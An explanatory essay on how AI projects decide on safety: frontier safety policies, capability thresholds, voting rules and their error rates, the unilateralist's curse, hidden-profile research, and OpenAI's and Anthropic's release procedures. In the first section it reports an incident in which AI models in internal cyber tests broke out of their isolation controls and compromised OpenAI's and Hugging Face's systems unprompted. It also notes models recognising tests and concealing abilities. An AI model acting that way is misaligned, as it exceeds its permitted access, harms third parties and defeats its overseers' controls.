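# How AI development projects make collective decisions on safety

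## Which safety decisions AI projects face and who takes part

An AI development project is any group that builds AI under one name, whether a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a research team, or an open community working on shared code. Each has to decide as a group what to do with AI that could cause serious harm. Members often judge the risk differently and the evidence is often inconclusive, so the decision depends a good deal on who has a say and what effect an objection can have.

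In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework is a frontier safety policy, which is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

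### The basic terms

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it does so. A training run sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. For the largest models, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't.

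A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, for instance whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring what it does.

Projects use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability that requires extra safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level, and the finding required stronger safeguards.

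These decisions require human judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Its staff weigh the scores together with everything else they know. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

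### The decisions, and which of them a project can take back

A project decides whether to begin a training run and, while it lasts, whether to continue. Engineers can also halt a run, save the current weights and resume later. OpenAI did something close to this in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems during a test and early evidence suggested that Astra might prove Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) records a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release, with its largest planned run still on hold in mid-August. The delay was expensive, but by October the company had resumed frontier training behind stronger defences, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*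 had proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Teams would then have to justify continuing a run instead of doing so by default.

A company can stop internal deployment, the use of its own model inside the company, just as easily by switching the model off, but the break-in shows that this doesn't always undo the harm. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop the agents, but it couldn't undo the intrusion, and its internal decision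 to run the tests had harmed another company as well as itself. By November, OpenAI had set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Release means making a model available outside the project, and how far a project can reverse it depends on the form of release. If people use the model through a service, the company can withdraw it, restrict it or correct a fault for every user at once. But the company can't undo harm that users have already done, and competitors may have trained their own models on the model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay private.

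When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned, which is why anyone who has them can reuse or modify it. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone determined can find a copy stored elsewhere. Users can remove the safeguards by further training, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall the models.

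Open weights let poorer institutions study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and let people keep sensitive data on their own computers. The fact that publishing weights can't be undone therefore doesn't settle whether to publish, but it does affect the order of the steps. A project can open a model to progressively larger groups, which Bengio and colleagues call staged release, and look for faults before the release becomes irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* argues for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and context, rather than on ideology or precedent.

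Publishing a finding, such as a method for defeating a safeguard, also can't be undone, because readers will still know the method even if the team retracts the paper. A team that withholds the finding can still publish it later, but until then the people who might fix the weakness don't know about it.

Projects also decide whether to accept a known risk, though this decision is easy to miss because it is often made as part of another. Safeguards never remove all risk, so someone must find the remaining, or residual, risk tolerable before a release goes ahead. A project can withdraw its acceptance at any time. Projects sometimes consider marginal risk instead, which is the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already impose. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it says so publicly,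 that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and that its own protections stay stronger than the competitor's. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

Finally, a project can stop. This is the easiest decision to reverse, at least in principle, and a company can stop even if no rule requires it to. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its safety policy to state that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require a pause (Anthropic, 2026).

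### Who decides, and who can leave

In a company, managers make the safety decisions. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and in some companies can overrule particular safety decisions. Some companies also have a further body, such as the trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic must now brief the trust regularly and lets it request outside review of the company's risk reports. Employees do the testing and give advice. They can resign, but the company keeps the model weights, chips and customers, so one person's departure rarely stops a project directly.

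In a research team, the authors decide what they publish, while funders decide whether to fund the next project. An author who disagrees can take their name off the paper, and the team then loses a colleague and some credibility. Bengio and colleagues worked under a similar arrangement, though they produced a report rather than a model. The writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content. A panel of representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, took ultimate responsibility. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it.

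An open community has maintainers, who control what goes into the shared version, and contributors, who propose changes to it. If the licence permits, a dissatisfied contributor can leave with a copy of the whole project and continue it under another name, which programmers call forking. Maintainers who ignore contributors for long therefore risk losing them. Forking also means that when maintainers refuse to publish something dangerous, their decision applies only to their own version.

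Real projects mix these forms. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. In such cases, a company's managers make the one irreversible decision, which is to release the weights, and anyone who then builds on the model inherits its flaws.

### Ways of deciding

Groups have a few procedures for turning several opinions into one decision. The table lists the pure forms. Open projects often use looser variants, called rough consensus and lazy consensus.

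| Way of deciding | A proposal passes when | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | every member supports it | block it |
| Consensus | members have reworked it until all accept it, including some who don't fully agree | force more discussion, stand aside or, in some groups, block |
| Consent | no one objects; nobody has to be in favour | block it, usually by giving a reason |
| Majority | more than half of the votes are in favour | vote against and lose |
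| Supermajority | a larger share fixed in advance, such as two thirds, is in favour | block only together with a large enough minority |
| Executive decision after advice | the person in charge, having heard the others, approves it | try to persuade that person |

People often use "consensus" for several of these rules, but the rules can lead to different decisions. A member who is unsure holds up a proposal under unanimity but lets it through under consent by keeping quiet. The choice of rule also affects how often a group approves dangerous proposals and how often it blocks harmless ones.

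The default when nobody reaches a conclusion also matters. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, an automated alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, without anyone having to win an argument for stopping. In an ordinary launch meeting, whoever wants a delay may well have to make the case for it.

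"Disagree and commit" is not in the table because it covers how members act after a decision, not who makes it. Members may argue freely beforehand, but afterwards everyone helps carry out the decision, including those who opposed it. Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems was using the phrase by the early 1990s, though others credit it to Andrew Grove of Intel, and Amazon adopted it as a leadership principle around 2010. The norm is meant to keep a group from stalling when it can't agree. This seems reasonable for a choice the group can revisit, since it can change course if the dissenter turns out to be right. It is much less reasonable for publishing weights, because the group can do little about them afterwards if the dissenter was right.

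In AI companies, executives make most safety decisions after receiving advice, including some decisions that sound more collective. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body drawn from several parts of the company, as providing "structured oversight and decision making", but the same sentence has the group making recommendations to leadership. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI gives the group the job of determining whether safeguards are sufficient and lists its "decision points", but the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The group does settle some questions itself, such as whether a doubtful case falls under the framework at all, but it does not decide on release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it recommends to leadership whether a model is safe enough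 to deploy.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of the framework, summarizes the procedure in four steps: a technical team tests, the advisory group recommends, leadership decides, and the board can overrule the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the company's safety policy. Deciding this way is quick and makes clear who is answerable, but it can mean that one or two people make the company's decision after hearing from colleagues who have no vote.

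### An invented release

Suppose a company has a new model ready. Three testers examine whether it could help someone attack a power grid; two judge it to be below the threshold and one above. Their manager must combine these judgments into a single finding and reports "probably below". The advisory group reads the report and recommends release through a service with extra monitoring, and the chief executive agrees. A committee of the board asks for a week's delay to see one more test. Meanwhile, the tester in the minority files a formal concern that the test was too easy, and receives a polite reply. An outside laboratory reviews a fuller version of the evidence than the public will get. The company releases the model and announces, "We are confident that our safeguards are sufficient," although the tester who filed the concern, and who still works there, has never been confident of this.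 A month later, users find a way around the monitoring, and managers must decide whether to suspend the service and what would justify restoring it. Volunteers who maintain a popular open tool for running the model argue on a mailing list over whether to merge code that makes the workaround easier.

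## How separate judgements are combined into one decision

The manager in the invented release had three findings, two below the threshold and one above, and reported "probably below". A stricter manager might have held the model back until all three testers put it below the threshold, and a looser one might have released it because one tester did. Over many models, the three managers would make quite different mistakes from the same findings, and the difference can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

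### Three reviewers and three rules

Suppose three reviewers each examine a model and vote to pass or block it. Each passes an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. They err independently, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose three reviewers judge a model independently, and each passes an unsafe model 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. If all three must agree to release the model, an unsafe one passes 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and a safe one 72.9% (0.9³). If a majority is enough, an unsafe model needs only two or three wrong votes, which it gets 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), and a safe model passes 97.2% of the time. If any one reviewer can release the model, unsafe models pass 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³) and safe ones 99.9%.

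A majority vote among three reviewers releases fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than a lone reviewer does. Giving each reviewer a veto cuts unsafe releases much further, but the group then blocks more than a quarter of the safe models.

Whether that is worth it depends on how common unsafe models are and how bad each mistake is. If 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, a majority vote would release about 10 of the unsafe ones and block about 25 of the 900 safe ones. With vetoes, the reviewers would release about one unsafe model and block about 244 safe ones. The veto prevents 9.6 unsafe releases but blocks about 219 more safe models, or roughly 23 for every unsafe release prevented. It is better than the majority vote if releasing an unsafe model is more than about 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

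An unsafe release that caused the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm would surely be worse than 23 blocked products. For a model whose worst fault is bad tax advice, a majority is probably good enough. The break-even figure also depends heavily on the share of models that are unsafe. It is about 250 if one model in a hundred is unsafe, and only 2.5 if half of them are. Projects don't know these numbers well. They rarely learn how many blocked models were safe, because nobody outside the project uses those models.

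### Why more reviewers may not help

The classic argument for letting many people vote is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the right one. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The three reviewers fit these conditions when they face an unsafe model. A single reviewer passes the model 20% of the time, while a majority passes it 10.4% of the time with three reviewers, 5.8% with five and 2.0% with nine.

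Both parts of this conclusion are contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, later theorists have started from other premises and reached rival results, including that the best group size can be small and that even enormous groups can remain fallible.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a safety review. Reviewers often read the same test report, use the same tools and come from the same team. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem of a model behaving better when it detects a test, and such a model could mislead all the reviewers at once. Suppose the three reviewers share one judgement, right or wrong, half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

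| What a release requires | Unsafe models passed, independent reviewers | Safe models passed, independent reviewers | Unsafe models passed, judgement shared half the time | Safe models passed, judgement shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.8% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 81.5% |
| A majority | 10.4% | 97.2% | 15.2% | 93.6% |
| Any one | 48.8% | 99.9% | 34.4% | 95.0% |

With shared judgement, the veto lets through thirteen times as many unsafe models as before, which is no better than a majority vote of independent reviewers. The break-even point is still about 23, because shared judgement halves both the number of unsafe releases the veto prevents and the number of safe models it blocks. So shared judgement is no reason to prefer the majority to the veto, but it makes both much less useful than they would be with independent reviewers.

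Adding reviewers hardly helps when they all rely on the same test, because an error in the test can mislead all of them. At least 10% of unsafe models would get through however many people voted, and nine reviewers voting by majority would still pass 11%. A project in this position would do better to commission a second, different test than to add a tenth reviewer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence, the two premises of most such theorems, are in fundamental tension. In a review, good evidence makes reviewers competent, but if they all rely on the same evidence, they will tend to go wrong together when it misleads. Giving each reviewer a different small part of the evidence makes their errors more independent but each reviewer less reliable.

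### Approval in series and in parallel

Economists have studied the same trade-off in the design of organisations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure combines the errors people make when they accept bad projects or reject good ones. It compares a hierarchy (a series arrangement), in which a project needs approval at each level in turn, with a polyarchy (a parallel arrangement), in which any of several people can approve a project alone. If each person independently accepts a project with probability p, two people in series accept it with probability p² and two in parallel with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

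Two of the reviewers above, working in series so that both must approve, pass 4% of unsafe models and 81% of safe ones. In parallel, where either can approve, they pass 36% and 99%. Adding a stage in series always lowers both figures, and adding an independent route to approval always raises both. A review counts as a stage only if the reviewers can stop the model. An advisory group like OpenAI's, whose recommendation executives can reject, is therefore not a separate stage, though it may well improve the executives' judgement.

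Sah and Stiglitz's 1984 working paper concluded that the conditions that favour polyarchies seem the more plausible ones. That may be right for ordinary investments, where a bad project loses roughly what a good one earns, but it doesn't apply to dangerous models. In the three-reviewer example, letting any one reviewer release a model is better than requiring all three to agree only if releasing an unsafe model does less than about five times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

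Reviews also take time and money. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) accounts for both when calculating the best size for a committee and the best level of consensus within it. If the three reviewers work one after another and stop as soon as the outcome is settled, requiring all three to agree takes about 2.6 reviews per model on average, while letting any one of them approve release takes about 1.2. The difference will matter to a company in a hurry, because most of the extra reviews under the stricter rule are of safe models.

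### The unilateralist's curse

Companies don't need their competitors' permission to release a model, so an unsafe model can be released if just one company approves it. Suppose three companies have each built a comparable unsafe model, and each has three independent reviewers who vote by majority. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving the model, each company has a 10.4% chance of releasing it, and the chance that at least one company does is 28.1%. If every reviewer could veto their own company's release, that chance would be 2.4%.

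Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general form of this problem. Several agents can each take some action that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, but they estimate the value of the action separately and with some error. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. When the action is in fact harmful and each agent has probability p of mistakenly thinking it good, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

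P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of agents. With N = 3 and p = 0.2 this gives the 48.8% in the table.

The probability p depends on how bad the action is. In the model, each agent's estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x, then p = 1 − F(−V). If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the action's true value is −1, a single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. No agent in this model is selfish or biased, and their average estimate may be very accurate, but the action goes ahead if even one agent's estimate is above zero.

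Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The winner may well have paid too much because, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less.

The curse also works in reverse. If any one person can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group acts too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, though they allow that some of those vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good. The same effect explains why the three reviewers block 27.1% of safe models (1 − 0.9³) when each has a veto.

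#### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose countering the curse with a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act or to block alone. They describe three ways to follow it.

The obvious way to reach agreement is for people to share their evidence and reasoning, but they may still disagree afterwards. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish how to make a virus more contagious.

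A person can also adjust their own judgement by asking what must be true if their vote decides the outcome. In the earlier example of the reviewers, one model in ten is unsafe. If any reviewer can release a model alone, a reviewer who thinks a model is safe faces a 2.4% chance, on her own evidence, that it is unsafe. But her willingness to release it changes the outcome only if both colleagues would block it, and in that case the chance that it is unsafe is 61%, so she should not release it.

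The same reasoning applies to a reviewer with a veto who thinks a model is unsafe. On her evidence alone, the chance that she is right is 47%. But her veto changes the outcome only if both colleagues would pass the model, and in that case the chance falls to about 4%, or odds of 23 to 1 against. The earlier break-even figure comes from these odds. If unsafe releases are harmful enough, she should use the veto even though she is probably wrong. This assumes that her evidence is no better than her colleagues'. If she has found a specific flaw that they haven't heard about, she should tell them, and until she does, their votes are only weak evidence that the model is safe.

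Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be when they can't communicate. If the action's value and the agents' errors in estimating it both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four the threshold is 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, partly because real benefits and harms seldom come as single numbers.

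Finally, people can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group or to a person with authority, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because the decision would no longer automatically fall to whoever is most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues prefer existing laws and institutions, or a majority vote. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its risks. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

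Holding a vote requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting it to those who could take the action. This rule is simple, but it excludes the people who would bear the consequences, as well as anyone who thought the project too dangerous and so never built the means to carry it out. A vote among frontier AI companies, for example, would exclude everyone who had declined to start one for that reason.

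#### Objections

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main historical objection, which is that much progress began with people who ignored the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards a better level of independence. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, goes further and argues that unilateral action is beneficial on the whole. It begins by complaining that people often use the argument to stop someone else from doing something they dislike.

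*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects more narrowly that people often treat the curse as a problem for any group of agents, when agents who reason properly about their situation can largely avoid it. This is compatible with the calculation above, in which the optimistic reviewer holds back once she considers when her vote matters, though that reasoning is hard for a tired reviewer the night before a launch.

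The model's assumption that everyone acts for the common good is a bigger problem in a company. Employees who own shares have much the same reason to favour release, and a vote won't cancel out a bias that all the voters have. Bostrom and colleagues say the benefit of voting depends on biases being at least partly independent. The case for waiting for others is strong when the decision is whether to publish weights, because nobody can reverse a mistaken release. It is much weaker when an employee is deciding whether to tell a regulator about a hazard, because the colleagues they would defer to may all benefit from silence.

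### Voting on reasons or on the conclusion

So far each reviewer has given one verdict, but a real review usually covers several questions, and the majority's answers can contradict each other. Suppose the project will release a model only if its capabilities were measured well and its safeguards hold. Three reviewers answer as follows.

| Reviewer | Capabilities were measured well | Safeguards hold | Release |
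|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority voting can produce an inconsistent group decision even when every reviewer is consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. For example, two of three reviewers may think the measurement was good, a different two may think the safeguards hold, and two may oppose release. The group then accepts both conditions for release but rejects release.

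List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule will fully solve the problem. If a procedure has to handle any set of consistent individual opinions, count all members equally and treat every question in the same way, it cannot always give the group consistent answers on connected questions like these. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a summary of the argument, points out that an expert panel can therefore contradict itself even though every member has reasoned correctly from their own findings.

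A project therefore cannot always follow the majority on both the conditions and the release. It can vote on the conditions and let those results decide, which would release the model above, or it can vote directly on release, which would withhold it.

Voting on the conditions gives the project reasons that fit its decision and that outsiders can check. If a majority judges the safeguards inadequate, engineers know what to fix. In the example, engineers don't know what to fix after a direct vote, because B and C blocked the model for different reasons and a majority disagrees with each reason.

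But a direct vote on release is more cautious. Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently. If both conditions hold, the group releases the model 80.3% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 70.5% when it votes on release. If the safeguards fail, those figures are 9.3% and 6.9%. Which method is better again depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

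As the checklist grows, voting on conditions can also lead to the release of a model that every reviewer thinks is unsafe. With three conditions, A may reject only the first, B only the second and C only the third, so each condition passes by two votes to one. Whoever writes the checklist therefore has some power over the result. Reviewers can also manipulate the result. C, for example, could block the model in the table by pretending to doubt the safeguards as well.

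A project can avoid the contradiction by requiring every reviewer to accept every condition. Anyone who accepts all the conditions must also accept release, so the group can't approve the conditions and reject release. This rule has the same drawback already calculated for the veto, and the group still needs a default for questions on which it splits.

### What gets lost in discussion

Counting votes makes no use of facts that only one reviewer knows. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* illustrates this with three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece of exonerating evidence. Each sees two points against the suspect and one in favour, so all three vote guilty. If they talked first, they would find three points in favour and two against.

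In what psychologists call a hidden profile, group members can identify the best choice only by combining what they know individually. Groups are bad at this. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes the original experiment, in which groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the others had four each. In some groups, every student read all the information. In others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good points, and no two students read the same good point. Together, the students in these groups still had the complete description, and the researchers warned them that they might not all have the same information.

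Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In one version of the divided condition, discussion made matters worse by raising the share of students who preferred candidate B from 61% to 75%. Disagreement at the start didn't help either. When the researchers split the misleading information so that some students leaned towards B and others towards candidate C, only 12% of groups chose A.

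Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. A fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. The same formula describes the unilateralist's curse. People also tend to remember and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer. Both effects work against a tester who is the only one who knows that a test was too easy.

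A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the pattern. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided than when everyone had all of it. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports from the same meta-analysis that the share of unique information a group brought out correlated with decision quality at 0.56, a large effect. Bringing up such information at all seems to matter more than discussing it at length, since the proportion of discussion time spent on it had a correlation of only 0.25.

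*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that share more information perform better. It also lists varied membership and members holding different information among the things that reduce sharing. A company that puts a biologist, a security engineer and a lawyer on the same panel does so because they know different things, but this makes them less likely to share what they know.

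Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid groups for choosing the best option, but the groups still chose it less often than they would have by guessing. Sharing all the facts isn't always enough either. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiments, reported in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people read a written discussion containing all the information and still rarely found the best option. They had formed a view from their own partial information and judged the new facts by whether they fitted it.

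AI agents have a similar weakness, at least in the models of 2025. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 65 such problems to groups of agents built on 15 models. The groups answered 30.1% correctly, while single agents with all the facts answered 80.7% correctly. On three of the problems, people in human groups were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. But agents, unlike the readers in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiments, used the facts well once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round, accuracy rose above 92% for both models they tried.

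A simpler procedure also worked well. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. They then summarised the evidence and voted. Accuracy for groups of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 3.7% to 80.0% on a sample of 18 problems. Human reviewers could easily try this in a meeting, though the experiment doesn't show that it would work as well for them.

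Appointing someone to argue against the favoured option has more mixed results. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. When one agent in four took an adversarial role, Li and colleagues saw accuracy double for GPT-4.1 but fall from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A dissenter with relevant knowledge is probably more useful than someone assigned to disagree.

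### False agreement and anonymous estimates

A group can also appear to agree when it doesn't. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American manual of parliamentary procedure, warns that requiring near-unanimity can lead to pseudoconsensus. Members don't want to oppose the leadership or seem obstructive, so they go along with a decision that satisfies nobody and that nobody really takes responsibility for.

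A veto can lose most of its benefit when lone objectors give way. If the three reviewers must all agree but a lone objector always gives way, the group passes every model that at least two reviewers support, which amounts to majority rule. Unsafe models then get through 10.4% of the time instead of 0.8%. If lone objectors give way half the time, the figure is 5.6%. The minutes would record every approval as unanimous, so a board member reading them couldn't tell whether a reviewer had given way.

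One way to prevent this is to collect opinions before anyone knows what the others think. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, experts give their estimates anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary, usually with reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Someone who would never contradict the chief scientist in a meeting may do so on an unsigned form. The form also keeps a record of the objection if the person who raised it later drops it. But with only three reviewers, everyone may guess who wrote what.

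Experts who give their estimates anonymously may still rely on the same evidence. If they have all read the same misleading report, their private estimates will share its error, and their agreement may look reassuring. Private estimates don't reveal a hidden profile either. When Stasser and Titus asked students for their preferences on a private questionnaire before the discussion, at most a quarter of those with divided information chose the best candidate. Averaging those answers would have given the wrong result even without social pressure.

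Circulating the estimates may do harm if people see them before the facts. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know what other members preferred, but only 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences and 7% if they exchanged preferences first. The experiments didn't test Delphi, but they suggest that a coordinator should first circulate what each reviewer found, without names or verdicts, and ask for the estimates later. A summary that contains only the average and the range would leave out what the others most need to know, such as why a single reviewer thinks the test was too easy.

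## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff write up the evidence before anyone gives a verdict, which is roughly the order that the hidden-profile experiments support. Their procedures have little in common after that. OpenAI decides on each launch separately, and an advisory group reviews the testers' findings and advises the chief executive. Anthropic assesses its models as a group every few months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve the assessment.

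### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's current rules date from April 2025. They cover any launch that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier review has dealt with the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and changes to existing models, such as publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further. It also includes an agent that only staff use, if the agent is a substantial advance.

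The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can use laboratory tools to carry out the whole process without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

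Testers begin with automated evaluations, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The testers use the model's most capable settings and a version that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker may find a way past the refusals. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, note anything that should affect how people interpret them, and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

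The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or, if the evidence is too thin, ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of attacks by human experts. A high score doesn't automatically put a model over the threshold, because the group also considers how good the tests were. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated some models as over a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. Anyone who wants the lower rating therefore has the burden of proof, as does anyone who wants to carry on after a monitoring alert under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

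If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. In it they list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each with the safeguards meant to prevent it, describe how well those work, and assess the remaining risk. They deal separately with malicious users and with misaligned models, which cause harm of their own accord. For example, to support a claim that its monitoring would catch malicious users in time, OpenAI could have testers try to open multiple accounts undetected, or measure how quickly staff fix a newly discovered way around the model's refusals. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing, so a full review like this is probably uncommon.

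The SAG considers both reports, along with any comparable models that other companies have released and how well those companies have protected them. It then has three options:

- If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, it recommends release.
- If it can't tell, it asks for more tests of the safeguards.
- If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends better ones, or a different form of release that would be safe enough.

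OpenAI doesn't list a plain recommendation against release, and it wants the group's requests to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Members could presumably say that no available safeguard is good enough, but the procedure steers them towards proposing a fix.

### The advisory group and the chief executive

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts any residual risk. The same person appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed, which OpenAI says brings in fresh views without losing experience. However, short terms also allow the executive whose launches the group reviews to remove a difficult member by not reappointing them.

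Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) don't have to agree, or even vote, before the group makes a recommendation. The chair, whom the chief executive chooses, makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The SAG could therefore recommend something that every member except the chair opposes. OpenAI has to document the group's decision and reasoning, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't require a record of how many members agreed.

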